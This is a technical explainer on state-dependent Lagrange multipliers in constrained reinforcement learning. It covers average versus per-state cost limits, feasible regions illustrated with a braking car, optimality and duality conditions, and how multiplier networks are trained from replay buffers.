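# State-dependent Lagrange multipliers for enforcing constraints at every state in reinforcement learning

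## Average limits, per-state limits and states that no policy can keep safe

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent acts step by step in an environment and learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. Many applications also need a limit on harm. For example, a delivery robot should arrive quickly without running into people. Constrained reinforcement learning adds such limits. It usually caps the average harm and enforces the cap with a single number, the Lagrange multiplier, which sets how much reward is worth giving up to avoid one unit of harm. A state-dependent Lagrange multiplier replaces that number with a function, normally a neural network, that sets this tradeoff separately for each situation the agent can be in. Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, trained such a network so that the limit would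 hold from every starting situation where it can hold at all. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, still call stable training of these networks an open challenge and propose a method to address it.

### One limit and one multiplier

The mathematical model behind the field is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities for the next state given the current state and action, a reward for each step, a distribution of starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy π is a rule that picks an action in each state, possibly at random. The value function V^π(s) is the total reward to expect from state s under that policy, with later rewards discounted:

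V^π(s) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, starting from s₀ = s.

With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 0.37 times as much as an immediate one. J(π) is the average of V^π(s) over the starting states, and ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy that maximizes it.

Limits enter through a second signal, the cost c, which is often 1 at a step where something bad happens and 0 otherwise. The cost value function V_c^π(s) is the expected discounted sum of costs from s: the same formula with c in place of r. Its average over the starting states is J_c(π). A constrained Markov decision process, the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman, is then the problem

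maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d,

where the designer chooses the threshold d. A discounted threshold is hard to read directly, but it corresponds roughly to a rate. Ma and colleagues wanted at most 10% of steps to be dangerous. If dangerous steps are spread evenly over time, that rate at γ = 0.99 gives d = 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10.

The standard way to solve the problem folds the limit into the objective. The Lagrangian is

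L(π, λ) = −J(π) + λ (J_c(π) − d),

with a scalar multiplier λ ≥ 0 that weighs cost against reward. Training alternates two moves. First the policy changes so as to lower L with λ held fixed, which means more reward and less cost at the current exchange rate. Then λ moves in proportion to the violation:

λ ← max(0, λ + α (J_c(π) − d)),

where α is a step size. This second move is dual ascent. Suppose λ = 0.5, α = 0.1, d = 10, and the current policy has an average cost of 14. The multiplier rises to 0.9, the next policy pays more attention to cost, and if its average cost comes out at 8, the multiplier falls back to 0.7.

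When reward and cost share a discount factor, the value of the combined signal r − λc is V^π minus λ times V_c^π. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) gives this property as a reason for the formulation's popularity. Any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can therefore carry out the policy step on the modified reward. The common baselines PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian use proximal policy optimisation and trust-region policy optimisation for this step.

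### What the average hides

Suppose an agent starts in one of four states with equal probability, and the cost limit d is 10. If a policy's cost values from the four states are 2, 4, 6 and 28, their average is exactly 10. The average constraint is satisfied and J_c(π) − d is zero, so dual ascent does not change λ, even though the cost value from one of the four states is nearly three times the limit.

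Lowering the cap on the average cost is a poor way to keep every start within the limit of 10. All the cost could come from one start, so the designer would have to cap the average at 2.5 to guarantee that none of the four exceeds 10. With a thousand equally likely starts the cap would be 0.01, and with a continuum of starts no positive cap is enough. The 2.5 cap would also rule out policies that respect the limit everywhere, such as one with costs of 2, 4, 6 and 10, which average 5.5. Raising λ works no better, because a single multiplier increases the penalty on cost equally at all four starts. Zhang and colleagues say the typical result is a policy that is too cautious in safe regions and still unsafe in hazardous ones.

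Ma and colleagues prove that if every possible start can meet the limit, a policy that keeps the cost from each start at or below d also keeps the average at or below d, because an average cannot exceed its largest term. This can fail when no policy can meet the limit from some starts, since those starts drop out of the per-state requirement but stay in the average. For example, if a fourth start costs 40 under every policy and the other three cost 2, 4 and 6, the average is 13.

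Ma and colleagues examined how cost varies across states in a simulated task where a robot collects bonuses among fixed and moving obstacles. Under TRPO-Lagrangian, the cost values of a batch of states were distributed roughly symmetrically, with a peak near the limit of 10. The average was therefore close to the limit, but about half the states exceeded it. A better method probably couldn't bring all of those states under the limit, because the batch comes from training data and, as they note, inevitably contains some states that no policy could keep safe.

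A per-state limit still averages over chance and adds up costs over time. Because the cost value function is an expectation, a state can satisfy V_c^π(s) ≤ d while individual runs from it go far over the limit. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that its own safety guarantee, a standard expected-cost limit, does not cover every realised trajectory. The sum inside the expectation also combines a dangerous moment with the harmless ones around it. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022) object to this in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* because a car has to keep its distance at every moment, and a good average distance does not prevent a collision in a single step.

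A cumulative cost can still bound the chance of ever entering a bad state. The probability of at least one bad step is never larger than the expected number of bad steps, so capping the expected number at 0.01 also caps the probability at 0.01. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) similarly rewrites probability limits as limits on cumulative costs, and tightens them so that the required probability of safety holds up to a chosen horizon. But the two kinds of limit are not equivalent, as *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. If one run in a hundred spends 50 steps in bad states and the rest spend none, the expected number of bad steps is 0.5, while the probability of entering a bad state is 0.01. A cap of 0.01 on the expected number would rule out that policy, although it meets the probability limit.

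### Three requirements under one name

Papers use "statewise" or "state-wise" for at least three requirements, which differ in strength.

Ma and colleagues limit the cost value separately for each start, requiring V_c^π(s) ≤ d for every starting state s that can satisfy it. This per-state limit applies to cumulative cost, as in the standard problem, but without averaging over starting states.

Yu and colleagues instead require a condition on the state to hold at every future step. The designer picks a function h that is at most zero in acceptable states, such as minus the distance to an obstacle, and the policy must keep h(s₀) ≤ 0, h(s₁) ≤ 0 and so on. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) also constrains every step. Its "state-wise constrained Markov decision process" puts a hard limit on the cost of each transition, so the constraint can depend on the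 action as well as the state.

A third group of methods constrains each action by its immediate effect on some energy-like function of the state. With a control barrier function B, a device from control theory, a common form of the one-step condition is

B(s′) ≤ (1 − α) B(s), with α between 0 and 1,

where s′ is the next state. A safety index, an energy-like function that a safe policy must keep at or below zero or reduce when it is above, leads to a condition of the same type.

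The per-state cost limit and the all-steps condition are equivalent in one case, when d = 0 and the cost is 1 exactly where h is above zero. The cost value is a sum of non-negative terms with positive weights, so it is zero only if every term is zero, which means that no violation ever occurs (or, in a random environment, that violations have probability zero). Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, and Zhang and colleagues use this equivalence to replace infinitely many conditions along a trajectory with one condition on its first state.

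When d is above zero, the all-steps condition still implies the cost limit, but a policy can meet the limit without satisfying the condition. At γ = 0.99 and d = 10, a policy can violate h ≤ 0 in each of the first ten steps and stay within the limit, with a total discounted cost of about 9.6. A policy that satisfies the condition for 230 steps and then violates it at every later step also stays within the limit, with a cost of about 9.9. This second policy would fail if the limit also applied from the states it reaches later, so it matters whether a paper imposes its limit only on starting states or on every state the policy visits.

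Adding the agent's remaining budget to the state as an extra variable turns a cumulative limit into a condition on every step. The budget starts at d, and each step subtracts the cost and divides what is left by γ to undo the discounting. Wachi and colleagues prove that the total discounted cost of a trajectory stays within d exactly when the cost of each step stays within the budget remaining at that step. Requiring this on every trajectory limits the cost of each run, which is stricter than limiting the expected cost.

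The one-step condition implies the all-steps condition only when B is a valid certificate, meaning that every state with B ≤ 0 satisfies h ≤ 0 and has an available action that meets the one-step condition. If the agent starts with B(s₀) ≤ 0 and meets the condition at each step, then B(s₁) ≤ (1 − α)B(s₀) ≤ 0, and the same argument applies to every later step. The second requirement tends to fail in practice, because real machines have limits on how hard they can brake or turn.

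### The braking car and the feasible region

A car approaching a stationary obstacle at speed v and distance x illustrates all of this. If its maximum deceleration is 5 m/s², it needs v²/(2 · 5) = v²/10 metres to stop, which is 10 m at 10 m/s and 40 m at 20 m/s. The car can avoid the collision exactly when x ≥ v²/10.

These states form the feasible region, the set of states from which at least one policy can satisfy the constraint. All other states are infeasible. For example, a car moving at 20 m/s with 39 m left has not hit anything, and h = −x is well below zero, but even under full braking it hits the obstacle 3.4 seconds later at about 3 m/s. Yu and colleagues distinguish the safe set, where the state condition holds now, from the feasible set, where some policy can make it hold permanently. This car is in the safe set but outside the feasible set.

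The region that a particular policy keeps safe is never larger than the feasible region. A driver who brakes at only 2.5 m/s² needs v²/5 metres to stop, or 80 m from 20 m/s, so at that speed distances from 40 m up to 80 m are feasible but outside this driver's region. Full braking protects every feasible state, so a single policy can satisfy a pointwise constraint over the whole feasible region. Full braking is also the least comfortable policy, but Yu and colleagues argue that the safest action is necessary only on the boundary of the feasible region.

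Ma and colleagues use this same example, with the same 5 m/s². The caption of their braking diagram reverses the inequality, so it labels states with distance at most v²/10 as feasible, when these are the states that no policy can keep safe. The appendix has it right. They trained a policy with an average constraint and a scalar multiplier, using starting states drawn uniformly from the true feasible region. They then drove the car from a grid of 10,000 starts and recorded the collisions. The collision-free starts matched the true region poorly. Averaging may not be the only cause, because the training constraint covered only ten predicted steps, and a short look-ahead can also shrink the region a policy keeps safe.

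Yang and colleagues isolated that second effect in a braking task, where the maximum deceleration is 10 m/s² and the stopping distance from speed v is v²/20. They required an online planning controller to avoid collisions within the next few steps of 0.1 seconds. With a short look-ahead, some runs that started inside the feasible region crashed because the controller braked too late. With a look-ahead of ten steps, its feasible region almost matched the largest one.

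A one-step condition that is not a valid certificate fails in the same way. A car at 20 m/s with 3 m left passes the test "no collision in the next 0.1 seconds", since it travels only 2 m, but it can no longer avoid a collision. The function B = v²/10 − x is valid for the 5 m/s² car because full braking keeps B constant, so a car that starts with B ≤ 0 always has an action that keeps it there. A valid condition can still reject safe actions. At 20 m/s with 50 m left, B is −10. Coasting for 0.1 seconds leaves 48 m and raises B to −8, which is safe, but with α = 0.1 the condition requires −9 or lower. A badly scaled certificate rejects more safe actions. When Yang and colleagues used a barrier function that required ten times the necessary distance, the region it accepted as safe shrank and the car began to brake at once.

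Whether a state is infeasible depends on the constraint. If a crash costs 1 and ends the run, a car that cannot avoid crashing has a cost value of at most 1. Its state is feasible under a per-state cost limit of 10 but infeasible under the all-steps condition. Results on "infeasible states" from papers with different constraints can therefore be compared only when each paper's constraint and threshold are known.

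The gap between a policy's region and the feasible region also changes during training. In the braking experiments of Yang and colleagues, the policy's region was small after 10 training iterations and close to the largest possible by 10,000. A violation early in training can therefore occur either because no policy can keep that state safe or because the current policy has not yet learned to, and the current policy's cost value does not distinguish the two cases. Ma and colleagues define their pointwise constraint only over feasible starting states, since no policy can satisfy it at the others. For the car, a formula gives the boundary of the feasible region. Most tasks have no such formula, and exact computation on a grid of states grows exponentially with the number of state variables. So a learning algorithm usually has to impose the constraint on a region whose boundary it does not know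 in advance.

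## Lagrange multipliers as functions of the state

Lagrange's method gives each constraint its own multiplier, so a pointwise constraint needs four multipliers for four starting states and a function λ(s) for a continuum of them. Before researchers applied this idea to reinforcement learning, engineers had long used multipliers that vary along a path in optimal control, the theory of how best to steer a known system. Richard Hartl, Suresh Sethi and Raymond Vickson surveyed that theory in 1995.

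### A one-step example

The starting state s is uniform on the interval from −1 to 1. The agent picks an action u ≥ 0, receives the reward −(u − 3)², and incurs the cost u + s². The run then ends. The reward is highest at u = 3. The cost limit is 2, and the s² term uses up more of it the farther s is from zero, whatever the agent does.

Under the average constraint, the average action can be at most 5/3, because the average of s² is 1/3. The reward curve bends downwards, so varying the action between starting states lowers the average reward. The best policy therefore chooses u = 5/3 everywhere, for a reward of −(4/3)², or about −1.78. For a given λ, the Lagrangian (u − 3)² + λ(u + s² − 2) is smallest at u = 3 − λ/2, so u = 5/3 corresponds to λ = 8/3. The policy's cost, 5/3 + s², exceeds 2 wherever |s| is above about 0.58, which is 42% of the starting states.

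Under the pointwise constraint the agent needs u ≤ 2 − s² at each start. Reward increases with u up to 3, so the best action is u = 2 − s² exactly. Setting this equal to 3 − λ/2 gives

λ(s) = 2(1 + s²).

The average reward is −28/15, or about −1.87.

| Start | Cost with the average limit | Action with the pointwise limit | Cost with the pointwise limit | λ(s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0 | 1.67 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.0 |
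| s = ±0.5 | 1.92 | 1.75 | 2.00 | 2.5 |
| s = ±1 | 2.67 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.0 |

The multiplier at a start state is the reward the agent would gain there per unit of extra allowance. At s = ±1 the limit keeps the action at 1, well below the preferred 3, so a little more allowance would raise the reward a lot. The scalar multiplier 8/3 happens to equal the average of λ(s) in this example. It is too high in the middle, where the agent gives up reward unnecessarily, and too low at the ends, where the agent breaks the limit.

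Dual ascent can also find the multiplier function. With step size 1, the update adds the violation at s to λ(s), which gives λ(s) ← λ(s)/2 + 1 + s². If λ is initially zero, the multiplier at s = 1 takes the values 2, 3, 3.5 and converges to 4, while the one at s = 0 takes the values 1, 1.5, 1.75 and converges to 2. The two sequences don't affect each other because here every start has its own multiplier and its own action.

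### Optimality conditions for a continuum of constraints

Write μ for the distribution of starting states. The problem is to maximise J(π) subject to V_c^π(s) ≤ d for every start s. A policy π and a multiplier function λ satisfy the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the standard test for a constrained optimum, when

- V_c^π(s) ≤ d at every start s;
- λ(s) ≥ 0 at every start s;
- λ(s) (V_c^π(s) − d) = 0 at every start s;
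- −∂J(π) + ∫ λ(s) ∂V_c^π(s) μ(s) ds = 0, where ∂ is the derivative with respect to the policy.

Zhang and colleagues derive their multiplier update from the last condition, stationarity. At an optimum, the policy gradients of the constraints, weighted by their multipliers and integrated over all initial states, exactly cancel the gradient of the reward. A scalar λ would come out of the integral, so every initial state would have the same weight.

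The third condition is complementary slackness, which is a single equation for an average constraint but one equation per start state here. The multiplier must be zero at any start state where the cost is strictly below the limit. A positive multiplier therefore means that the optimal policy's cost from that state equals the limit.

Ma and colleagues write the condition as either λ(s) = 0 with the cost below the limit, or λ(s) > 0 with the cost equal to it. This leaves out the case where the multiplier is zero and the cost equals the limit. If the reward in the one-step example were −(u − 2)², the best action would still be 2 − s², but the multiplier would be 2s². At s = 0 the cost would equal the limit and the multiplier would be zero, because a larger action would lower the reward even if the limit allowed it.

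They also read a finite positive multiplier as a sign that the state is on the boundary of the feasible region. The example does not bear this out. Its multiplier is at least 2 at every start, yet the action u = 0 costs at most 1, so every start is well inside the feasible region. The limit binds because the agent wants more reward than the limit allows, and the start itself may be quite safe. (A multiplier that grows without end is a different matter, since that can happen when no policy meets the limit.)

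A common way to require safety at every step is to set the cost limit to zero. Every safe state then meets the limit with equality, so complementary slackness holds there whatever λ(s) is. With this limit, dual ascent can raise the multiplier at a state but never lower it, because the violation is never negative. Yu and colleagues avoid this problem by using a reachability value function, which is the worst constraint value on the future path. It is negative wherever the path keeps some margin, so the multiplier there can decrease.

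### Multipliers along a path

Optimal control plans a whole path x(t), usually with a known model of the system. A pure state constraint h(t, x(t)) ≤ 0 has to hold at every moment, so there is again a continuum of constraints, one per instant. *Maximum Principles* (Chachuat, 2009) lists the conditions for such problems. The multiplier is a non-negative function of time, and its product with h is zero, so it can be positive only while the path touches the constraint boundary. The costate, which is the rate at which the remaining cost changes with the state, can also jump when the path reaches the boundary. Chachuat warns that no general theorem had yet proved the whole list.

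Jumps in the costate appear even in very simple problems. Suppose a drone flies forward at constant speed for two seconds, starting and ending at height 0. It controls its climb rate u, at a cost of u²/2 per second, and must stay above a steep roof whose ridge, 1 metre high, it passes at t = 1. The optimal path climbs at 1 m/s to the ridge and then descends at 1 m/s, for a total cost of 1. With a ridge of height H the cost is H², so at H = 1 it increases at a rate of 2 per metre of ridge height, and the multiplier must integrate to 2 over time. But the path touches the roof only at t = 1, so complementary slackness makes the multiplier zero at all other times. A function that is zero except at one point has an integral of zero, so the multiplier must be a point mass of 2 at t = 1, and the costate jumps by 2 there.

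A rounded roof spreads this weight over an interval. If the roof's height is 1 − (4/3)(t − 1)², the optimal path follows the surface from t = 0.5 to t = 1.5, and the multiplier is an ordinary function equal to 8/3 there. With the sharper roof 1 − (25/9)(t − 1)², the path follows the surface only from t = 0.8 to t = 1.2, and the multiplier is about 5.6. As the roof sharpens further, the multiplier becomes taller and narrower, and its integral approaches 2.

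The general theory has the same form. In *Analyzing a Maximum Principle for Finite Horizon State Constrained Problems* (2019), the multiplier of a state constraint is a measure, which assigns weight to sets of times and need not have a value at each time. In *On Optimality Conditions in Control Theory* (2016), each constraint has a non-negative measure with weight only on the times when the constraint holds with equality.

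The measure does not always have point masses. *On the Relation Between Two Approaches to Necessary Optimality Conditions* (2017) gives conditions under which it has none where the path joins or leaves the boundary, as with the rounded roof. In an example from *Second order analysis of control-affine problems with scalar state constraint* (2014), however, the constraint is active from time 1 to time 2 and the multiplier jumps by 1 at the end.

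The same thing can happen over states in reinforcement learning. If the agent in the one-step example cannot observe s, it must play the same action at every start. The pointwise limit then requires u ≤ 2 − s² for every s, so the best action is u = 1, which reaches the limit only at s = ±1. Complementary slackness makes the multiplier zero at all other starts, but stationarity requires a total weight of 4, so all of that weight must be on two points that have probability zero. A multiplier function can only approximate this, for example with λ = 400 on the outermost 1% of starts and zero elsewhere.

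This matters for multiplier networks, whose output is finite and normally varies continuously with the state, so they can approximate a point mass only with a tall, narrow spike. A policy network is somewhere between the two versions of the example, because its actions can depend on the state but it shares its parameters across all states. Every start in the modified example is also feasible, so a true optimum can have large multipliers at a few hard but feasible states.

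### Limits on visits

A different route to state-dependent multipliers starts from how often the agent is in each state. The state density of a policy is the expected discounted number of visits,

ρ^π(s) = the sum over t of γ^t times the probability that s_t = s.

A state that the agent never leaves has a density of 1/(1 − γ), or 100 at γ = 0.99. In a continuous state space, the discounted sum gives a density in the usual sense. *Density Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Qin, Chen and Fan, 2021) sets a lower and an upper limit on the density at every state, ρ_min(s) ≤ ρ^π(s) ≤ ρ_max(s). Its motivating example is a fleet of electric vehicles in Manhattan, where each charging station has limited capacity.

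The multipliers become changes to the reward. Total reward is the integral of ρ^π(s) times the expected reward at s. If σ₊(s) ≥ 0 is the multiplier of the upper limit, the Lagrangian subtracts the integral of σ₊(s)(ρ^π(s) − ρ_max(s)). Both terms multiply the same density, so together they are the total reward of an ordinary problem in which the reward at s is lower by σ₊(s), plus a constant. The multiplier σ₋(s) of the lower limit enters with the opposite sign:

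new reward = r(s, a) + σ₋(s) − σ₊(s).

Qin and colleagues alternate between finding a policy and updating the multipliers. They first use an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to find a policy for the current modified reward. They then estimate that policy's density and apply dual ascent at each state, for instance σ₊(s) ← max(0, σ₊(s) + α(ρ^π(s) − ρ_max(s))). If a station has a limit of 2 and a density of 3, and α = 0.5, the reward for being there falls by 0.5 before the next round. The loop stops when all limits and complementary slackness hold. They also prove that the method comes within a bounded error of the optimum even when policy updates are imperfect.

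Chen and Ames (2019), in *Duality between density function and value function*, had already built the same loop for systems with known dynamics, where a differential equation called the Liouville equation describes how the density of states changes over time. To keep a robot out of a danger area, they limit the density inside that area, and the multiplier σ(x) is an extra running cost that applies while the robot is there. To ban the area entirely, they set the limit to zero, and σ can again only rise because a density is never negative. They applied the method to robot navigation and traffic control in simulation and to a real Segway.

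Average constraints are a special case. Qin and colleagues show that a limit on average cost is a limit on the integral of ρ^π(s) times the cost at s. A scalar multiplier λ lowers the reward at s by λ times the cost there. This penalty is already a function of the state, but the designer fixes its shape in advance through the cost signal, and training sets only its scale. A separate density limit at every state cannot be reduced to this form, because it would take one cost signal and one value function per state.

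### Starts and visits compared

Yu and colleagues cite both density papers as preliminary studies of state-by-state constraints. Their constraint, like those of Ma and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, applies to starting states, and its multipliers behave differently from those in the density papers when a run has more than one step.

The Lagrangian with multipliers on starts is the average over s₀ of −V^π(s₀) + λ(s₀)(V_c^π(s₀) − d). Each unit of cost in a run from s₀ is therefore weighted by λ(s₀), wherever it occurs. Suppose runs begin equally often at A, with λ = 1, and at B, with λ = 5, and both pass through the same corridor equally often. A policy that depends only on the current state cannot treat the two groups differently there, so its objective weights cost in the corridor by the average multiplier, 3. This average also depends on the policy, because the policy influences which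 runs reach the corridor. The policy step is therefore a standard reinforcement learning problem only if the agent remembers where it began. Density multipliers avoid this requirement because they fix the reward at each state during the policy step, so any standard algorithm can optimise it.

The guarantees also differ, because a density limit averages over starts. If one start in a thousand always leads to a hazardous state and no other start does, the density there is at most about 0.001 per visit. A limit of 0.01 allows this, even though that start is certain to reach the hazard. A limit on each start rules this out, but it limits only the total cost of a run, not where the cost occurs. In the one-step example every visited state is a start, so this distinction disappears.

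### Why the dual problem can fall short

For any multiplier λ ≥ 0, the maximum over all policies of the reward minus the λ-weighted constraint violations is an upper bound on the reward of any policy that satisfies the constraints. The dual problem is to find the multiplier that minimizes this bound. If the minimum is above the best reward achievable within the constraints, the difference is the duality gap, and dual ascent converges to the wrong value or does not converge.

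For finitely many average constraints, Santiago Paternain and colleagues showed in 2019 that the duality gap is zero under mild conditions, although the problem is not convex in the policy. This holds because averages are linear in a policy's density over states and actions. For any two policies, some randomised policy has a density halfway between theirs, so the reachable combinations of average reward and average cost form a convex set. A straight line touches that set at the constrained optimum, and its slope is the multiplier.

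With a limit at every start, this argument breaks down in several places. One is the assumption of deterministic policies, made by Yu and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues. Suppose every start offers a risky action with reward 1 and cost 1 and a safe action with reward 0 and cost 0, and the limit is 0.5. Under an average constraint, a deterministic policy can take the risky action at half of the starts and earn 0.5, so averaging over starts has the same effect as randomizing. Under the pointwise constraint, it must take the safe action everywhere and earns 0. The lowest dual bound is 0.5 in both cases, at λ = 1, so the pointwise problem has a duality gap of 0.5. Dual ascent cannot settle here, because the agent takes the risky action whenever λ(s) is below 1, which raises λ(s), and the safe action whenever λ(s) is above 1, which lowers it.

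A randomised policy closes the gap in that example by taking the risky action half the time at every start, but randomising does not help in general. Suppose that from X the agent moves to Y with probability p and otherwise stops, that at Y it takes a risky action with probability q, and that runs begin equally often at X and at Y. Suppose also that a coin flip before each run chooses between the policies p = q = 1 and p = q = 0. Runs from X then reach Y half the time and always take the risk there, while runs from Y take it half the time. A single policy with p = 1/2 and q = 2/3 gives the same overall numbers of visits and risky actions, but its risk is 1/3 from X and 2/3 from Y, instead of 1/2 from each. Matching the average does not match each start, so the sets of costs reachable from all starts at once need not be convex.

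Slater's condition, the usual condition for multipliers to exist in a convex problem, requires a policy that satisfies every constraint strictly. With infinitely many constraints, the policy must satisfy all of them by at least some fixed positive margin. No policy can do this when the limit on a non-negative cost is zero. Even when the condition holds, the multiplier may be a measure rather than a function of the state, as in the example with a single shared action.

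The papers mostly handle the duality gap by making assumptions. In a footnote, Ma and colleagues assume a zero gap for simplicity and add that in their experiments the multipliers still indicated feasibility in environments where this assumption may fail. Chen and Ames prove that the gap is zero for continuous systems, assuming that the value problem and the density problem have unique, differentiable solutions. Qin and colleagues prove that their two problems share an optimal policy if both are feasible and the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions hold.

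### Does a pointwise limit cost reward?

Ma and colleagues prove two theorems that compare the pointwise constraint with the average one at the same limit d. Theorem 8, covered in the previous section, shows that when every starting state is feasible, any policy that meets the pointwise constraint also meets the average one. The best reward under the pointwise constraint therefore cannot be higher than under the average one, because the agent chooses from a smaller set of policies.

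Theorem 9, in the June 2021 version of the paper, claims the opposite inequality, that the best reward under the pointwise limit is at least as high as under the average limit. It assumes that the starting states and the policies form convex sets, that the reward value is concave and the cost value convex in both starting state and policy, and that Slater's condition holds at each starting state. Slater's condition makes every starting state feasible, so Theorem 8 also applies, and the two theorems together would imply that the two best rewards are equal.

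The one-step example, which is not from their paper, contradicts this. Take the reward and the cost as functions of the start and of the action at that start, which is how the proof uses them. The reward −(u − 3)² is concave, the cost u + s² is convex, and u = 0 leaves a margin of at least 1 everywhere. All the assumptions hold, yet the pointwise optimum earns −1.87 and the average optimum −1.78. One could object that a policy is a whole function of the state and not an action. The version with a single shared action meets that objection, since each policy is then just a number u and the assumptions hold as written. The pointwise optimum there is u = 1 with a reward of −4, while the average optimum remains −1.78. (The proof additionally assumes a policy flexible enough to optimise every state separately, which the statement of the theorem does not mention.)

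The error is in a lemma that Ma and colleagues credit to Bertsekas. They write that if f(x, y) is convex in x and y together, then minimising it over y gives a concave function of x. The standard result is that this function is convex. For example, minimising f = x² + y² over y gives x², which is convex. In general, take two points x₁ and x₂ with minimisers y₁ and y₂. By convexity, f at the midpoint of (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) is at most the average of the two minimum values. The minimum over y at the midpoint of x₁ and x₂ is therefore also at most that average, as convexity requires.

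The proof uses the lemma to move an average over starts inside a function. It defines G(λ, s) as the smallest value of the Lagrangian at start s, and argues that

- the average problem's dual value is at least the maximum over λ of G at the average start;
- this in turn is at least the average over starts of the maximum of G;
- and that is at least the pointwise problem's dual value.

In the example, G(λ, s) = λ(1 + s²) − λ²/4, and its maximum over λ is (1 + s²)². The four quantities in the argument are, in order, 1.78, 1.00, 1.87 and 1.87. The middle step requires 1.00 ≥ 1.87, and it would be correct only if the function were concave in s.

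The correct direction of the inequality follows without assuming convexity. A scalar multiplier is a constant multiplier function, so maximising the dual over all functions cannot give a lower value than maximising it over constants. In the minimisation form that Ma and colleagues use, the pointwise dual value is therefore at least the average one. When neither problem has a duality gap, the pointwise reward is at most the average reward.

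The pointwise problem can instead have the higher reward when some starts are infeasible, because it imposes no limit there. If the limit in the one-step example is lowered to 0.5, starts with |s| above about 0.71, or 29% of the total, cannot meet it under any action. The average constraint still includes their cost, which forces u = 1/6 everywhere and a reward of about −8.03. The pointwise problem allows u = 3 at those starts, and its reward is about −5.04. Using the safest action, u = 0, at the infeasible starts would still give about −7.68. The higher reward comes with a higher average cost than under the average constraint.

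When every start state is feasible and both methods use the same limit, the pointwise constraint cannot explain why a multiplier network earns more reward than a scalar multiplier. Either the scalar method did not reach its optimum, or the network's policy violates the limit from some start states.

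## Training a multiplier function from sampled states

To train a multiplier function, Ma and colleagues begin with a Lagrangian that adds up the constraints of all feasible starting states:

L_sum(π, λ) = −J(π) + the sum over feasible starts s of λ(s) (V_c^π(s) − d).

A program cannot evaluate this, because the range of the sum depends on the unknown feasible region and because a continuous state space has infinitely many starts. But each new run supplies one start drawn from the starting distribution μ, so Ma and colleagues replace the sum with an average over μ:

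L_avg(π, λ) = the average over s from μ of [ −V^π(s) + λ(s) (V_c^π(s) − d) ].

Sampling can estimate an average. The algorithm draws some starts, computes the bracket with learned value functions, and takes the mean.

### Scaling each constraint by its probability

Their Theorem 7 states that the average leads to the same policy as the sum. If μ(s) is positive, then V_c^π(s) ≤ d holds exactly when μ(s)(V_c^π(s) − d) ≤ 0 holds. Scaling the constraints in this way therefore changes neither the set of allowed policies nor the reward, and the best policy stays the same. The Lagrangian of the scaled problem contains the sum of μ(s)λ(s)(V_c^π(s) − d), which is the average in L_avg. Only the multipliers change:

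λ_sum(s) = μ(s) λ_avg(s).

Suppose the one-step example of the previous section had only two starts, s = 0 with probability 0.9 and s = 1 with probability 0.1. Their multipliers in the average form are 2 and 4, as before. In the sum form they are 1.8 and 0.4, so s = 1, which has the tighter limit, has the smaller multiplier. Only the average-form multiplier equals the reward the agent would gain at a start per unit of extra allowance there.

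The scaling does affect how fast dual ascent works. With a separate multiplier for each state, a start with probability 0.001 gets one update in a thousand, so a violation there can last a long time. (A network also changes the multiplier at a state when it trains on neighbouring states, which a later section covers.)

If μ(s) is zero, the scaled constraint becomes 0 ≤ 0, which every policy satisfies. For example, if all training runs of the braking car begin below 10 m/s, no constraint covers a start at 20 m/s, and the network can only extrapolate the multiplier there. The starting distribution is therefore part of the safety requirement. For the all-steps condition, Yu and colleagues prove that if the starts cover the whole feasible region, any policy that meets the constraint keeps that region safe.

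Infeasible starts are a bigger problem for the equivalence, because the average includes them and the sum does not. The proof of Theorem 7 treats every start with positive probability as feasible. The theorem also assumes that an optimal multiplier exists. None exists if some start exceeds the limit by a fixed margin under every policy, because raising the multiplier there always raises the Lagrangian.

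Yu and colleagues cap the multiplier instead. They prove that as the cap goes to infinity, the solution approaches that of a problem that maximises reward from feasible starts and minimises the worst violation from infeasible ones. Their proof optimises the policy separately inside and outside the feasible region, which a policy network with shared parameters cannot do exactly. Infeasible starts were common in their drone experiment. A third of training runs began in violation, because the drone had to stay between 0.5 and 1.5 metres high but its starting height was drawn uniformly between 0.25 and 1.75 metres.

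### Starting states and the replay buffer

The algorithms do not sample from μ. They sample from a replay buffer, a store of past transitions from which they draw random batches. Write Q(s, a) for the expected reward after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on, and Q_c(s, a) for the corresponding cost. Apart from a term that encourages random actions, the policy loss of Ma and colleagues is

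the average over s from the buffer of [ −Q(s, a) + λ(s) (Q_c(s, a) − d) ], with a from the current policy.

The policy parameters are updated by gradient descent on this loss and the multiplier parameters by gradient ascent. Yu and colleagues use the same form with their reachability value function in place of the cost. Zhang and colleagues also define their Lagrangian over the starting distribution but estimate it from the buffer. *SafeRL-Kit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a toolkit that reimplements several safe reinforcement learning methods for simulated driving, likewise writes the dual problem as an average over starting states but updates both networks from the buffer.

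Very few states in a buffer are start states. Ma and colleagues store 500,000 transitions from runs of up to 1,000 steps. If every run lasts 1,000 steps, one stored state in 1,000 is a start state, and about 77% of batches of 256 contain none.

The scaling argument, applied to the buffer distribution, shows that the multiplier update imposes V_c^π(s) ≤ d at every state in the buffer, not just at starting states. This is stricter when the cost limit is positive, as the first section explained. The buffer also holds states that only earlier, worse policies reached. If an early policy brakes too late, it leaves infeasible states in the buffer even when every starting state was feasible. The multipliers at those states rise, although no starting-state constraint applies to them.

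A scalar multiplier has a milder version of the problem. The scalar method in *SafeRL-Kit* compares the limit with the average cost value over the buffer, so it caps the average over recently visited states, which can differ from the average over starting states.

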